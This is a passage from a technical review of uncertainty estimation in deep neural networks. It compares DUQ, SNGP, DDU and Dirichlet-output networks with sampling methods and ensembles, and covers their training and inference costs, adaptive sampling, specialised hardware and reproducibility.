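K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

where σ sets how quickly the match declines with distance. If σ = 0.1 and the typical gap per coordinate is 0.1, K_c is 0.61. If the gap is 0.3, K_c is only 0.011. The network predicts the class with the largest K_c, and a small largest value means high uncertainty. These values don't have to add up to one, so a cactus can match both "cat" and "dog" poorly.

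Training pushes K_c towards 1 for the correct class and towards 0 for each of the others. After each batch of examples, the algorithm moves every centroid towards the average position of its class in that batch, but only slightly, which keeps training stable.

To prevent collapse, DUQ adds the gradient penalty λ(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)². The gradient ∇ₓ measures how fast the sum of the matches K_c changes as the input changes, and the penalty is high when this rate is well above or well below 1. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, the network trained with this penalty was certain only near the training data. A one-sided penalty, which discouraged only rates above 1, worked much worse. But the two-sided penalty doesn't guarantee the lower bound, because it constrains the rate of change in only one direction at each input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why the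 two-sided penalty works speculative.

DUQ gives one score for both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A photograph that could be a cat or a dog may land between the two class centroids. If the centroids are far apart, the photograph will match both poorly, as would a photograph of a cactus. Training can move the centroids of overlapping classes closer together, so that an ambiguous photograph matches both better, but van Amersfoort and colleagues had no formal way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

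### SNGP

Liu and colleagues start from the worst case, in which the labels of unfamiliar inputs could follow any pattern. The safest prediction is then a weighted average of the classifier's prediction for a familiar input and equal probabilities for every class. The weight on the classifier's prediction is the chance that the input is familiar. For example, if a two-class classifier would give "cat" a probability of 0.95 on a familiar input, and the input has a 20% chance of being familiar, the safest probability for "cat" is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.59. Liu and colleagues estimate the chance that an input is familiar from its distance to the training data.

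The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is a residual network that uses spectral normalisation and has a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, as its output layer. Under this distribution, inputs with features h and h′ tend to have similar raw scores when exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2) is close to 1. The variance of a raw score is small near the training features and returns to its value before training far from them.

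An exact Gaussian process must compare every pair of training examples, which takes too much computation for a large dataset. SNGP approximates it with random features:

Φ(h) = √(2/D) cos(−Wh + b)

The method draws W and b at random once, before training, and then keeps them fixed. Liu and colleagues use D = 1,024 such features. The product Φ(h)ᵀΦ(h′) approximates the similarity above, so the output layer only needs a weighted sum of features. The full procedure is as follows:

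1. Train the network and the output weights β_k for each class k with cross-entropy and a penalty on large output weights, applying spectral normalisation after every step.
2. In the last run through the training data, add up Σ_k⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢₖ(1 − pᵢₖ)ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, pᵢₖ is the probability of class k for example i, and Φᵢ is its random feature vector. Then invert the result. This is the Laplace approximation for the output weights.
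3. For a new input, compute Φ in one pass. The raw score of class k has mean Φᵀβ_k and variance ΦᵀΣ_kΦ.
4. Average the softmax probabilities over the Gaussian distribution of raw scores with these means and variances.

Suppose 400 training photographs have nearly the same random feature vector, of length 1, and the network gives a class probability of 0.5 on all of them. Another photograph with these features has a variance of 1/(1 + 400 × 0.25), or about 0.01. If the class probability on the 400 photographs were 0.99, that variance would be about 0.20. The variance therefore depends on both how many similar training examples there are and how confidently the network classifies them. A photograph of a cactus whose feature vector is perpendicular to theirs keeps the starting variance of 1. Averaging over such widely varying raw scores makes its class probabilities more even.

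Like other Bayesian last layers, SNGP is deterministic only if step 4 uses a formula. Liu and colleagues instead averaged ten random samples in their image and language experiments, so outputs for the same input could differ slightly between runs, even though each run used the body of the network only once.

Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of SNGP separately on two-dimensional problems. Without spectral normalisation, the uncertainty of a network with a Gaussian process output still largely followed the boundary between the classes. The full SNGP behaved much more like a Gaussian process applied directly to the inputs, with uncertainty rising away from the data.

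### DDU

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps an ordinary softmax classifier and adds a separate score for unfamiliarity. Training uses cross-entropy, residual connections and spectral normalisation. One more pass through the training set then provides the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c of the features in each class. For a new input with features z, DDU computes the density

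q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

where π_c is the share of training examples in class c and N is a Gaussian density. A low density means high epistemic uncertainty. If the density is high, the entropy of the softmax output indicates aleatoric uncertainty. If the density is low, DDU treats the class probabilities as unreliable.

For example, suppose a classifier uses a single feature, z, to tell cats from dogs. The two classes are equally common, and z follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −2 for cats and 2 for dogs. The correct probability of "dog" given z is then 1/(1 + exp(−4z)).

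| Input | Feature z | Probability of "dog" | Softmax entropy | Density q(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Ambiguous photograph | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.054 |
| Cactus | 7 | almost 1 | almost 0 | 0.0000007 |

A density threshold of 0.01 would accept about 99% of cats and dogs. The ambiguous photograph passes, and its high entropy shows that the classes are hard to tell apart. The cactus fails, even though the softmax gives one class a probability of nearly 1. If feature collapse had put the cactus at z = 2, its density and entropy would match those of the clear dog.

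The two scores are not fully independent. If the standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, the density at z = 0 would drop to about 0.0003, and the ambiguous photograph would also count as unfamiliar.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested the separation of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, with pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy separated clear from ambiguous digits but took arbitrary values on clothing. Feature density separated clothing from digits when the network had residual connections and spectral normalisation. The densities overlapped in two older designs that had neither. This fits the collapse explanation, but the networks also differed in other ways. As the training set grew, feature density increased while softmax entropy stayed about the same, as expected if density reflects epistemic uncertainty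 and entropy reflects aleatoric uncertainty.

DDU uses separate models for the two scores because one model may not produce both well. The class Gaussians can describe the features adequately but still give poorly calibrated class probabilities. The softmax layer is trained to give good probabilities but does not estimate density.

### Networks that output a Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. For K classes, it has positive parameters α₁, …, α_K, and its density at the probabilities p₁, …, p_K is proportional to Πₖ pₖ^(αₖ − 1). The average probability of class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the parameters. A larger α₀ concentrates the distribution around its average, and researchers often interpret α₀ as the amount of evidence.

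Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and rabbits outputs one of these two distributions:

| Parameters | Average probabilities | Total α₀ | Standard deviation of P(cat) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 0.22 | 0.206 |
| (200, 100, 100) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 400 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |

The top row is meant for an input about which the network has little evidence, and the bottom row for a familiar but ambiguous one. An ordinary softmax classifier could output only the average, which is the same in both rows. Both scores in the table have exact formulas, so the network can compute them in one pass without sampling.

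The three main families differ in how they obtain the parameters:

- Prior networks train on familiar and unfamiliar examples. For a cat, the target might be (101, 1, 1), and for an unfamiliar training image it is (1, 1, 1), which treats all class probabilities as equally plausible.
- Evidential networks use only familiar examples. The original version minimises the expected squared error of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, plus λ times the divergence from (1, 1, 1).
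- Posterior networks set α_c = 1 + N_c p(z | c), where N_c is the number of training examples in class c and a separate model estimates the density p(z | c) of the features. Far from all the training features, the parameters should return to 1.

Posterior networks therefore depend on the feature space much as DDU does. Shen and colleagues found that the density models in posterior networks can perform poorly even with a moderate number of features.

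### Can ordinary labels teach epistemic uncertainty?

A training label specifies an example's class, but not how uncertain the network should be about the class probabilities. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) uses the example of a coin to show why this matters.

Suppose a coin lands heads in six of ten tosses, and a learner must report a distribution over the coin's probability of heads. Its loss is the negative log-probability (−ln) of each observed toss, averaged over the tosses and over values drawn from that distribution. Reporting exactly 0.6 gives a loss of 0.673, while splitting the belief equally between 0.4 and 0.8, which also average 0.6, gives 0.766. Because the loss is convex, it is lower at the average value than when averaged over the two values, as with the averaged predictions of an ensemble.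 Minimising it therefore leads to complete certainty after ten tosses as well as after 10,000.

Evidential networks avoid this with the penalty λ on concentrated distributions, but the reported uncertainty then depends on λ. In a simulation with a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues measured the spread of the best report on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (complete ignorance). At λ = 0.00001, the spread was 0 even after ten tosses. At λ = 10, it was 9.96 after ten tosses and still 4.87 after 100,000. Because the spread did shrink with more data, the simulation is better evidence that the uncertainty depends on λ than that it never goes away.

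Shen and colleagues say that the proofs in that paper contain an error in the treatment of entropy, but they reach a stronger conclusion by another route. They show that several Dirichlet training losses are equivalent. If η(x) is the vector of true class probabilities for a familiar input, the ideal output under these losses is

α(x) = 1 + η(x)/λ

With λ = 0.01 and true probabilities (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the target is (51, 26, 26). The formula doesn't include the size of the training set, so the target is the same however many images are used. The total α₀ of 103 therefore comes from the choice of λ and is not a count of 103 pieces of evidence. The same result holds for posterior networks, even though their formula contains N_c, because training can adjust the features and densities to compensate.

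The theorem applies to an ideal network trained with unlimited data, but experiments showed the same pattern. When Shen and colleagues added training data, accuracy improved but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant, even though genuine epistemic uncertainty would have fallen.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compare evidential networks with a standard obtained by drawing many training sets of the same size, training an ordinary network on each, and recording how much the predictions vary. They used 100 such training sets in a simulation with one input variable and two classes. The evidential networks' distributions differed substantially from this standard, especially where there were no training data, and changing λ didn't fix the problem.

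They also explain why the penalty is needed. Some losses depend only on the average prediction, so (2, 1, 1) and (200, 100, 100) have the same loss. Without a penalty, repeated training on the same data gave very different amounts of evidence. Other losses average over draws from the Dirichlet distribution, as in the coin example. With these losses, the evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. The penalty stabilises training, but it does so by setting a total "uncertainty budget" for the training examples.

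A different loss function may not solve the problem. In a more general analysis, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) concludes that no loss seems to reward faithful epistemic uncertainty the way standard losses reward accurate class probabilities.

### What remains useful, and what newer versions change

As Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge, these results don't rule out good OOD detection, which only requires unfamiliar inputs to score higher than familiar ones. Shen and colleagues add that Dirichlet-output networks work much like energy-based detectors. If αₖ = exp(zₖ), then −ln α₀ is exactly the energy score. They found that smaller values of λ consistently improved OOD detection on CIFAR-10. Smaller values raise the target evidence for familiar images without adding data, so the improvement supports their reading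 of α₀ as a detection score rather than a measure of knowledge.

The uncertainty estimates may not rank inputs usefully either. Hofman and colleagues found evidential and posterior networks among the worst at detecting far-OOD images on ImageNet, and they link this to the critique. The link is indirect, because the theorems concern the size of the uncertainty on familiar inputs, while detection depends on how the network handles unfamiliar ones.

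Newer versions change the penalty, relax the training constraints, add density estimates or use a more flexible distribution. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) argues that these versions still lack a principled link to epistemic uncertainty. It replaces probability with possibility theory, in which the most plausible option has a value of 1 and the values don't need to sum to a fixed total. A prediction is as plausible as the best-fitting set of weights that could produce it. The network learns a Dirichlet-shaped approximation to these plausibilities.

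This gives the training target a clearer meaning, but the derivation assumes a highly flexible network, and the loss still has an adjustable penalty. The loss for each example also doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so it is unclear whether the reported uncertainty would shrink at the right rate as the training set grows.

Distillation deals with the missing information more directly. Shen and colleagues train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one Dirichlet-output network to match the distribution of their predictions. The single network therefore learns from sets of class probabilities that disagree, not just from labels. In their experiments, its epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, and it detected OOD images better than most of the standard Dirichlet methods. It is deterministic and needs one pass at prediction time, but its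 uncertainty comes from disagreement among several networks, as in a deep ensemble. It learns that disagreement only on the training inputs, so its output for other inputs, such as a cactus, still depends on how well it generalises.

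## What does each cost to train and to run?

Estimating uncertainty takes computation during training, memory to store the network, and further computation for each prediction. A method can need little of one of these but a lot of another. For example, distilling an ensemble into a Dirichlet-output network adds computation during training to reduce the computation needed for each prediction.

### Training runs, weights and forward passes

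Hofman and colleagues used ten members for the deep ensemble and 100 passes for both Monte Carlo dropout and a mean-field variational network. The table is based on these settings, and P is the number of weights in the plain network. For ResNet-50, the image network they used on ImageNet, P is about 25 million.

| Method | Training runs | Stored numbers | Forward passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
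| Plain network | 1 | P | 1 |
| Ten-member deep ensemble | 10 | 10P | 10 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | P | 100 |
| Mean-field variational network | 1 | 2P | 100 |
| DDU | 1, plus one pass through the training set | P, plus a mean and covariance for each class | 1, plus a density calculation |

Gillis and Trappenberg write that methods generally need more resources the closer they come to having explicit members and to covering the whole network. That fits training, where the deep ensemble needs the most resources of any method in the table. The ensemble also needs more storage than any other method except DDU, whose covariances can take up far more. At prediction time, however, the two stochastic networks need ten times as many passes as the ensemble.

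Whether the ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation overall depends on how many predictions the system will make. As a rough rule, training on one image takes as much computation as three forward passes, because computing the gradients takes about twice as much work as computing the output. Hofman and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks for 20 epochs, or rounds through the data, with about 1.28 million images in each. Training one network this way takes the equivalent of roughly 77 million forward passes, so nine extra networks take about 690 million. The ensemble uses 90 fewer passes per prediction than Monte Carlo dropout, so it makes up the difference after about 7.7 million predictions. At one prediction per frame, a camera recording 24 frames a second would reach that number in less than four days.

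Running passes in parallel gives an answer sooner, but the total computation stays the same. Ten graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most neural networks, can evaluate all ten members of an ensemble at once. A single GPU can process many copies of a photograph together, with different units of the network switched off for each copy. This is harder with a variational network, because every copy needs its own set of weights.

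Sampling also takes less computation if the randomness enters late in the network. With a Bayesian last layer, the rest of the network runs only once per input. In ResNet-50, the last layer turns 2,048 features into 1,000 class scores with about 2 million multiplications, while the whole network uses about 4 billion. Drawing the last layer's weights 100 times would add about 5% to the multiplications in one pass. Hofman and colleagues also drew 100 samples for SNGP, but these took far less computation than 100 passes of Monte Carlo dropout.

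### The hidden cost of DDU

DDU needs one forward pass, but its density model can take up more memory than the network. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so a covariance matrix over them has 2,048² entries, or about 4.2 million. With a separate matrix for each of 1,000 classes, DDU has to store about 4.2 billion numbers. At four bytes each, they take up 17 gigabytes, compared with 0.1 gigabytes for ResNet-50's weights. The matrices are symmetric, so storing each duplicated entry only once can nearly halve this.

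Using the matrices also takes a lot of computation. Measuring the distance from a new photograph to every class takes about 4.2 billion multiplications, roughly as many as the forward pass, so it can roughly double the arithmetic of a method that needs only one pass.

ImageNet also has too little data to estimate the matrices. Each class has at most 1,300 training images, which is fewer than the 2,048 dimensions, so each estimated covariance matrix has zero variance in more than 700 directions. The density formula needs the inverse of this matrix, which doesn't exist. Adding a small constant to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible but doesn't save any memory.

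Sharing one covariance among all the classes solves most of these problems. The density model then needs about 4.2 million numbers for the covariance and 2 million for the class means. It can rescale the features once and compare the result with every mean, which takes about 6 million multiplications. However, every class gets the same shape. If photographs of one class vary much more than those of another, the shared covariance will be too narrow for the first class and too wide for the second. Another option is to store only a variance for each feature in each class, again about 2 million numbers, but this ignores correlations between features.

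### Measured training costs

On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues needed about 3 hours to train a single model on one GPU and about 25 hours for ensemble-based methods. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 30 minutes and 5 hours. The whole study took about 1,500 GPU hours.

The ImageNet figures leave out most of the original training, because every network started from weights already trained on ImageNet. The ensemble's ten members all started from the same weights and differ only through the randomness of further training, so they are less varied than they could be. They are more like the ensembles that Lion and colleagues built by splitting one training run than like ten networks trained from scratch. The CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights, and that ensemble took ten times as much training as a single network.

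Single-pass deterministic methods can differ greatly in the computing resources they need for training. Ni and colleagues compared several on Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of 120 breeds, using the same GPU and batch size.

| Method | Memory (GB) | Training time per epoch (s) | Prediction time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.3 | 36 | 52 |
| Evidential network | 12.3 | 37 | 52 |
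| Prior network | 26.4 | 86 | 52 |
| Posterior network | 12.4 | 106 | 96 |
| DUQ | 27.3 | 248 | 52 |
| DAEDL | 12.3 | 37 | 264 |

DUQ took almost seven times as long to train as an ordinary network, so a five-member deep ensemble would have taken less time. DUQ's gradient penalty probably slows its training. Minimizing the penalty requires calculating how a gradient changes with the weights, which takes a second round of differentiation and more memory for intermediate results. Prior networks took more than twice as long as an ordinary network, probably because they also process unfamiliar images at every step.

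DUQ's extra training didn't produce a usable classifier on this dataset. DUQ's accuracy was 13%, compared with 56% for the ordinary network, although DUQ reached 89% on CIFAR-10. Ni and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own, which trained in 37 seconds per epoch, but they tuned each competitor's settings.

Density estimation can make prediction much slower. One pass through DAEDL, an evidential network that fits Gaussians to the features after training, took five times as long as one pass through the ordinary network.

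### What a distribution over weights adds to training

A mean-field variational network stores a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, which takes 2mn numbers for an m × n weight matrix W. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) reduce this to 2r(m + n) by writing W as a product of two narrow matrices, W = ABᵀ, where A is m × r and B is n × r. The network learns distributions over the entries of A and B.

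A small r greatly reduces the number of parameters. In the paper's text classifier, one matrix assigns 256 numbers to each of 30,522 word pieces. An ordinary mean-field distribution over that matrix needs 15.6 million parameters, but the version with r = 16 needs just under 1 million. The weights are also no longer independent, because entries in the same row of W share a row of A.

Toure and Stephens trained the classifier to recognise positive and negative film reviews. They measured memory and time per epoch in a separate controlled test.

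| Network | Stored numbers (millions) | Peak memory (MB) | Time per epoch (s) | Full training (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational, r = 16 | 1.5 | 358 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Variational, ordinary matrices | 19.8 | 721 | 6.5 | 23.1 |
| Five-member deep ensemble | 49.6 | 670 | 19.0 | 64.7 |

Both stochastic networks trained faster than the ensemble of deterministic ones. The narrow matrices cut storage to a thirteenth but shortened each epoch by only 9%, so most of the difference in total training time must have another cause, such as the number of epochs. On smaller networks, Toure and Stephens found almost no gain in training speed.

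The ordinary variational network took less computation to train than the ensemble but was considerably less accurate. It classified 75.2% of reviews correctly, compared with 80.6% for the version with narrow matrices, 81.2% for a plain network and 82.5% for the ensemble.

Sampling methods can also use more storage than an ensemble. Toure and Stephens tested SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through late in training. For the same text classifier, SWAG stored 208 million numbers, about 21 times as many as the plain network and four times as many as the five-member ensemble.

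Variational training takes more compute and memory if each step averages over several draws of the weights, because each draw needs its own forward and backward pass and the GPU must store the intermediate results. Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, divide the draws among several GPUs. With eight draws and four GPUs, all the GPUs process the same batch of images, each using two of the draws, and then average their gradients.

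Dividing the draws among GPUs scaled almost perfectly when the number of draws grew in proportion to the number of GPUs. When the total work stayed fixed, the usual approach of giving each GPU different images was faster because it avoids loading the same images several times. But dividing the draws lets each GPU crop or otherwise alter the shared images in its own way, and Özdemir and colleagues found that this variety reduced the number of epochs needed. Deep ensembles are still easier to divide among GPUs, since their members don't have to exchange anything during training.

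The optimiser IVON, introduced in 2024, removes most of the extra memory and computation needed to train a mean-field network. The widely used optimiser Adam already stores two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. IVON replaces the second with an estimate of how sharply the loss curves. At each step it draws weights w = μ + σε and computes the gradient g there. Averaged over many draws, gε/σ equals the average curvature, because in a bowl-shaped region the gradient is higher where ε is positive. IVON then computes the standard deviation σ from the curvature, much as the Laplace approximation does. Its memory use and time per step are close to Adam's, which made it practical to train mean-field networks as large as the language model GPT-2. Prediction still takes several passes to average over the resulting distribution.

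### How many passes are enough?

Suppose the probability of "cat" varies from pass to pass with a standard deviation s. For independent passes, variances add up, so the sum of T predictions has a variance of Ts². Dividing the sum by T gives an average with a variance of s²/T. The typical error of the average, called the Monte Carlo error, is therefore

s/√T

If s is 0.2, the error is about 0.063 after 10 passes, 0.02 after 100 and 0.01 after 400. Halving the error takes four times as many passes.

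Using too few passes also makes the estimate of mutual information too low. With one pass it is always zero, because there is no other prediction to compare against. If the predictions differ only slightly, the average estimate from T passes is about 1 − 1/T of the true value, so with ten passes it is roughly 10% too low. This hardly affects the ranking of inputs, because the factor is the same for all of them, but a threshold chosen with 100 passes may not suit a system that uses ten.

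Some inputs need far fewer passes than others. If "dog" has an average probability of 0.75 and no other class comes close, a handful of passes will identify the most likely class. If "dog" has 0.46 and "cat" has 0.44, the error in the estimated gap has to be much smaller than 0.02. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.11 across passes, reducing the error to 0.01, half the gap, takes about 120 passes.

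In *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, Denoodt and Hess (2026) choose the number of forward passes separately for each input. After some of the passes, their method computes a lower and an upper bound on the average probability of each class. It stops when the leading class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound.

To justify this rule, Denoodt and Hess use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a probability of at least 95%, all contain the true averages. This guarantee holds whenever the method stops. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals are narrower but would not justify the rule, because they are valid only for a number of passes fixed in advance, and each additional check is another chance to stop on a misleading estimate.

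They tested the rule on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, using a Laplace approximation over all of a network's weights. As the benchmark, they used the most likely class from 1,000 separate passes.

| Passes per image | Average time per image (s) | Agreement with 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.125 | 98.4% |
| 136 | 0.566 | 99.8% |
| 200 | 0.813 | 99.8% |
| Adaptive, 48.6 on average | 0.253 | 99.8% |

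No fixed number of passes below 136 matched the adaptive method's agreement. The adaptive method used 2.8 times fewer passes than 136 but was only 2.24 times faster, because calculating the bounds took 0.055 seconds per image. To limit this overhead, it checked the bounds at only eight points, the first after 16 passes and the last after 200.

Half the images needed 24 passes or fewer, but a quarter needed at least 183. About 10% were still undecided at the limit of 200, and for these the method returned the leading class without a guarantee. Every prediction that met the stopping rule agreed with the benchmark.

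The saving applies to choosing a class, which is easier than estimating uncertainty. Denoodt and Hess also derive a rule for estimating all the class probabilities to a chosen accuracy, and another for deciding whether any class reaches a given probability. The second would suit selective prediction, but they tested neither rule in their experiments. None of the rules covers mutual information. The guarantee covers only the Monte Carlo error, not the quality of the approximate posterior. Even with adaptive sampling, a prediction took about 60 times as long as one pass.

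### Ensembles that share weights

BatchEnsemble reduces the storage an ensemble needs. Its members share one weight matrix W, and member m uses

W_m = W ∘ (r_m s_mᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies matching entries, and r_m and s_m are vectors belonging to that member. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each member adds only 3,048 numbers to the shared 2 million. Ten members increase the storage by 1.5%, compared with 900% for ten separate layers. Each member still needs its own computation through the network, although a GPU can carry out all of them as one large batch.

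BatchEnsemble's members may be too similar to provide useful disagreement. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* found that they almost never disagreed on handwritten digits and that their weights were nearly identical. The cosine similarity between members was about 1, the value for vectors pointing in the same direction. This was a small network with four members, so the result might not carry over to large ones. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tried to force the members apart by starting their vectors at right angles to one another, but this gave no benefit over the simpler standard method, which starts them with random signs.

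Another approach is to share the whole body of the network and train several output layers on top of it. Hofman and colleagues include a version with ten output layers, which takes little more compute than one pass. But every output layer receives the same features, so if feature collapse has given a cactus the features of a dog, all ten will classify it as a dog rather than disagree.

### Replacing samples with a formula

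Some methods calculate how uncertainty spreads through the network, so that they don't have to draw samples. Suppose a unit multiplies its inputs by random weights and adds up the results. Weight j has mean μⱼ and variance σⱼ², its input has mean mⱼ and variance vⱼ, and all of them are independent. The output then has

mean = Σⱼ μⱼmⱼ

variance = Σⱼ [μⱼ²vⱼ + σⱼ²(mⱼ² + vⱼ)]

For example, a weight with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, applied to an input with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.04, contributes 1 to the mean and about 0.05 to the variance. If the sum is roughly Gaussian, standard formulas give its mean and variance after the activation function, and these become the inputs to the next layer. The two equations contain three weighted sums where an ordinary layer has one, so the whole calculation takes about as much computation as three forward passes. This method also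 makes the network deterministic at prediction time.

The formula can be inaccurate because it assumes that the units' outputs are independent. Units in one layer receive the same uncertain inputs, so their outputs tend to vary together. Suppose two units each have a variance of 1 and always rise and fall by the same amount. If a later unit subtracts one from the other, the true variance of the result is 0, but the formula gives 2. If the later unit adds them, the true variance is 4, but the formula still gives 2. These errors can build up over many layers, and tracking every covariance would bring back DDU's storage problem.

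A formula loses much less when only the last layer is random. The features are then fixed numbers, so the mean m and variance v of each raw score are exact for the chosen Gaussian distribution over the weights. Only the softmax step needs an approximation. With two classes and a Gaussian difference between their scores, the average probability is approximately

1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

If m is 2, the probability is 0.88 with no variance and about 0.78 with a variance of 4. This calculation takes less computation than averaging ten random samples, as Liu and colleagues did for SNGP, but it can't represent any uncertainty in the body of the network.

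Distillation replaces sampling with additional training. For a ten-member ImageNet ensemble at the settings of Hofman and colleagues, training one more network takes about 77 million passes, and producing its training targets with the ensemble takes another 13 million. The distilled network saves nine passes per prediction, so it makes up for these extra passes after about 10 million predictions. Unlike the ensemble, it has no separate members that can disagree about a new input.

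### Chips that generate random numbers in memory

Counting passes understates the energy a variational network needs, because every pass also requires a new random number for each weight. A network with 25 million weights needs 2.5 billion random numbers to make 100 passes over one photograph. *A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ, Write-Free FeFET GRNG* (Enciso, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a digital chip that generates these numbers and writes the resulting weights back to memory uses about 6.2 times as much energy per operation as a deterministic network. At that rate, 20 passes would take about 124 times as much energy as one deterministic prediction.

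Their design generates the random numbers inside the memory that stores the standard deviations. Each storage cell contains 16 transistors, which the manufacturer sets to random states once. For each random number, a circuit selects eight of the 16 and adds their currents. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight, and the sums follow a roughly Gaussian distribution. Setting the transistors again for every number would wear them out within about 30 hours, by one estimate.

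Generating one random number takes 640 attojoules, 560 times less than with the most efficient earlier generator for Bayesian networks. For the 2.5 billion numbers above, the energy would fall from 0.9 millijoules to 0.0016 millijoules. The currents failed standard statistical tests of whether they were Gaussian and random, but this had almost no effect on accuracy when Enciso and colleagues simulated a network for finding missing people in aerial photographs.

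Each pass still takes substantial energy even when random numbers take little to generate, because converting the analogue currents into digital values accounts for 99% of the energy in a full matrix multiplication on this chip. Generating the random numbers accounts for only 0.4%. The design saves more by splitting each weight into μ and σε. The chip computes the part with μ once and repeats only the random part, which takes a third of the energy of computing both.

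Enciso and colleagues also limited the randomness to the last layer, which they sampled 20 times. The random layer needed 24 memory tiles, while the rest of the network used 1,659 ordinary arrays. They estimate that each image takes 3.7 millijoules and 13.8 milliseconds, excluding a few operations that need a separate processor. These figures come from measurements of individual transistors combined with simulations, since nobody has built the complete chip.

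### Repeatable answers and deadlines

A stochastic network can give different decisions for the same input. Suppose a system answers only when the average probability of its preferred class is at least 0.70, and that for one photograph this average would be 0.71 over unlimited passes. With 100 passes and a standard deviation of 0.2 between them, the Monte Carlo error is 0.02, so the system will decline to answer about 31% of the time. An accident investigator would want to know which decision the system made and be able to reproduce it.

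Software usually generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a value called the seed. The same seed produces the same numbers, so a system that logs its seeds can repeat a prediction. It may also have to log the software version and the order in which it processed the inputs, because both can change which random numbers go to which weight. A simpler solution is to draw 100 sets of weights or dropout patterns once and use them for every input, which turns the stochastic network into a fixed ensemble. The photograph above will then always fall on the same side of the threshold, but the predictions will be no more accurate.

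Deterministic networks aren't perfectly repeatable either. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and GPUs don't always use the same order. The differences are normally far smaller than a Monte Carlo error of 0.02, but they can still change a decision that is almost exactly at the threshold.

Software safety standards emphasize the longest possible computation time more than the average. DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, requires reviewers to check the code's worst-case execution time. ISO 26262, the equivalent for road vehicles, requires an upper estimate of execution time and memory. Both standards were written with conventional software in mind. A stochastic network with a fixed number of passes can meet a time limit as predictably as an ensemble of the same size, but it is harder to test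 because it may pass a test with one set of random numbers and fail with another.

Adaptive sampling is less useful when a system must guarantee a response time. In Denoodt and Hess's experiment, the average prediction took 0.253 seconds, but an undecided image used all 200 passes, which take 0.813 seconds, not counting the time to compute the bounds. A fixed 136 passes, at 0.566 seconds, would suit such a system better. The adaptive method still saves energy, and lowering the maximum number of passes would shorten the worst case if the system can decline to answer when it reaches that maximum.

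These costs affect where stochastic networks are used. Enciso and colleagues report that Bayesian networks have had little commercial use in devices that process data on the spot, such as drones, because sampling takes too much computation and memory. A drone filming 24 frames a second has about 40 milliseconds to process each image. Weather forecasting has fewer constraints. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts issues forecasts a few times a day, which leaves time for dozens of runs, and it uses both kinds of network. Its AIFS Single model, in operation since February 2025, produces one deterministic forecast. AIFS ENS, in operation since July 2025, feeds random noise into a network to produce many forecasts, whose spread indicates the uncertainty.

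## Is a deterministic network easier to interpret?

Karunanayake and colleagues write that added randomness makes a stochastic network's outputs harder to interpret. A user might want to know why the network labelled a photograph "dog", why it was uncertain about the label, or whether a score called "epistemic uncertainty" measures a lack of knowledge. Randomness could make one of these questions harder to answer without affecting the others.

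### Why did the network make this prediction?

An attribution map explains an image classifier's output by giving each pixel a number for its contribution to a class score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes such a map by passing the score back through the network. At each layer, it divides the score among the units that produced it, keeping the total the same. For a one-layer network that computes 2x₁ − x₂, the inputs x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 give a score of 5, to which x₁ contributes 6 and x₂ contributes −1.

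With fixed weights, each attribution method gives one map per input and class, though two methods may give different maps. In a stochastic network, the map also changes from pass to pass. Suppose the next pass draws a network that computes x₁ + 2x₂. The score is still 5, but x₁ now contributes 3 and x₂ contributes 2. A measure of disagreement between the predictions would be zero, even though x₂ counts against the class in the first network and for it in the second.

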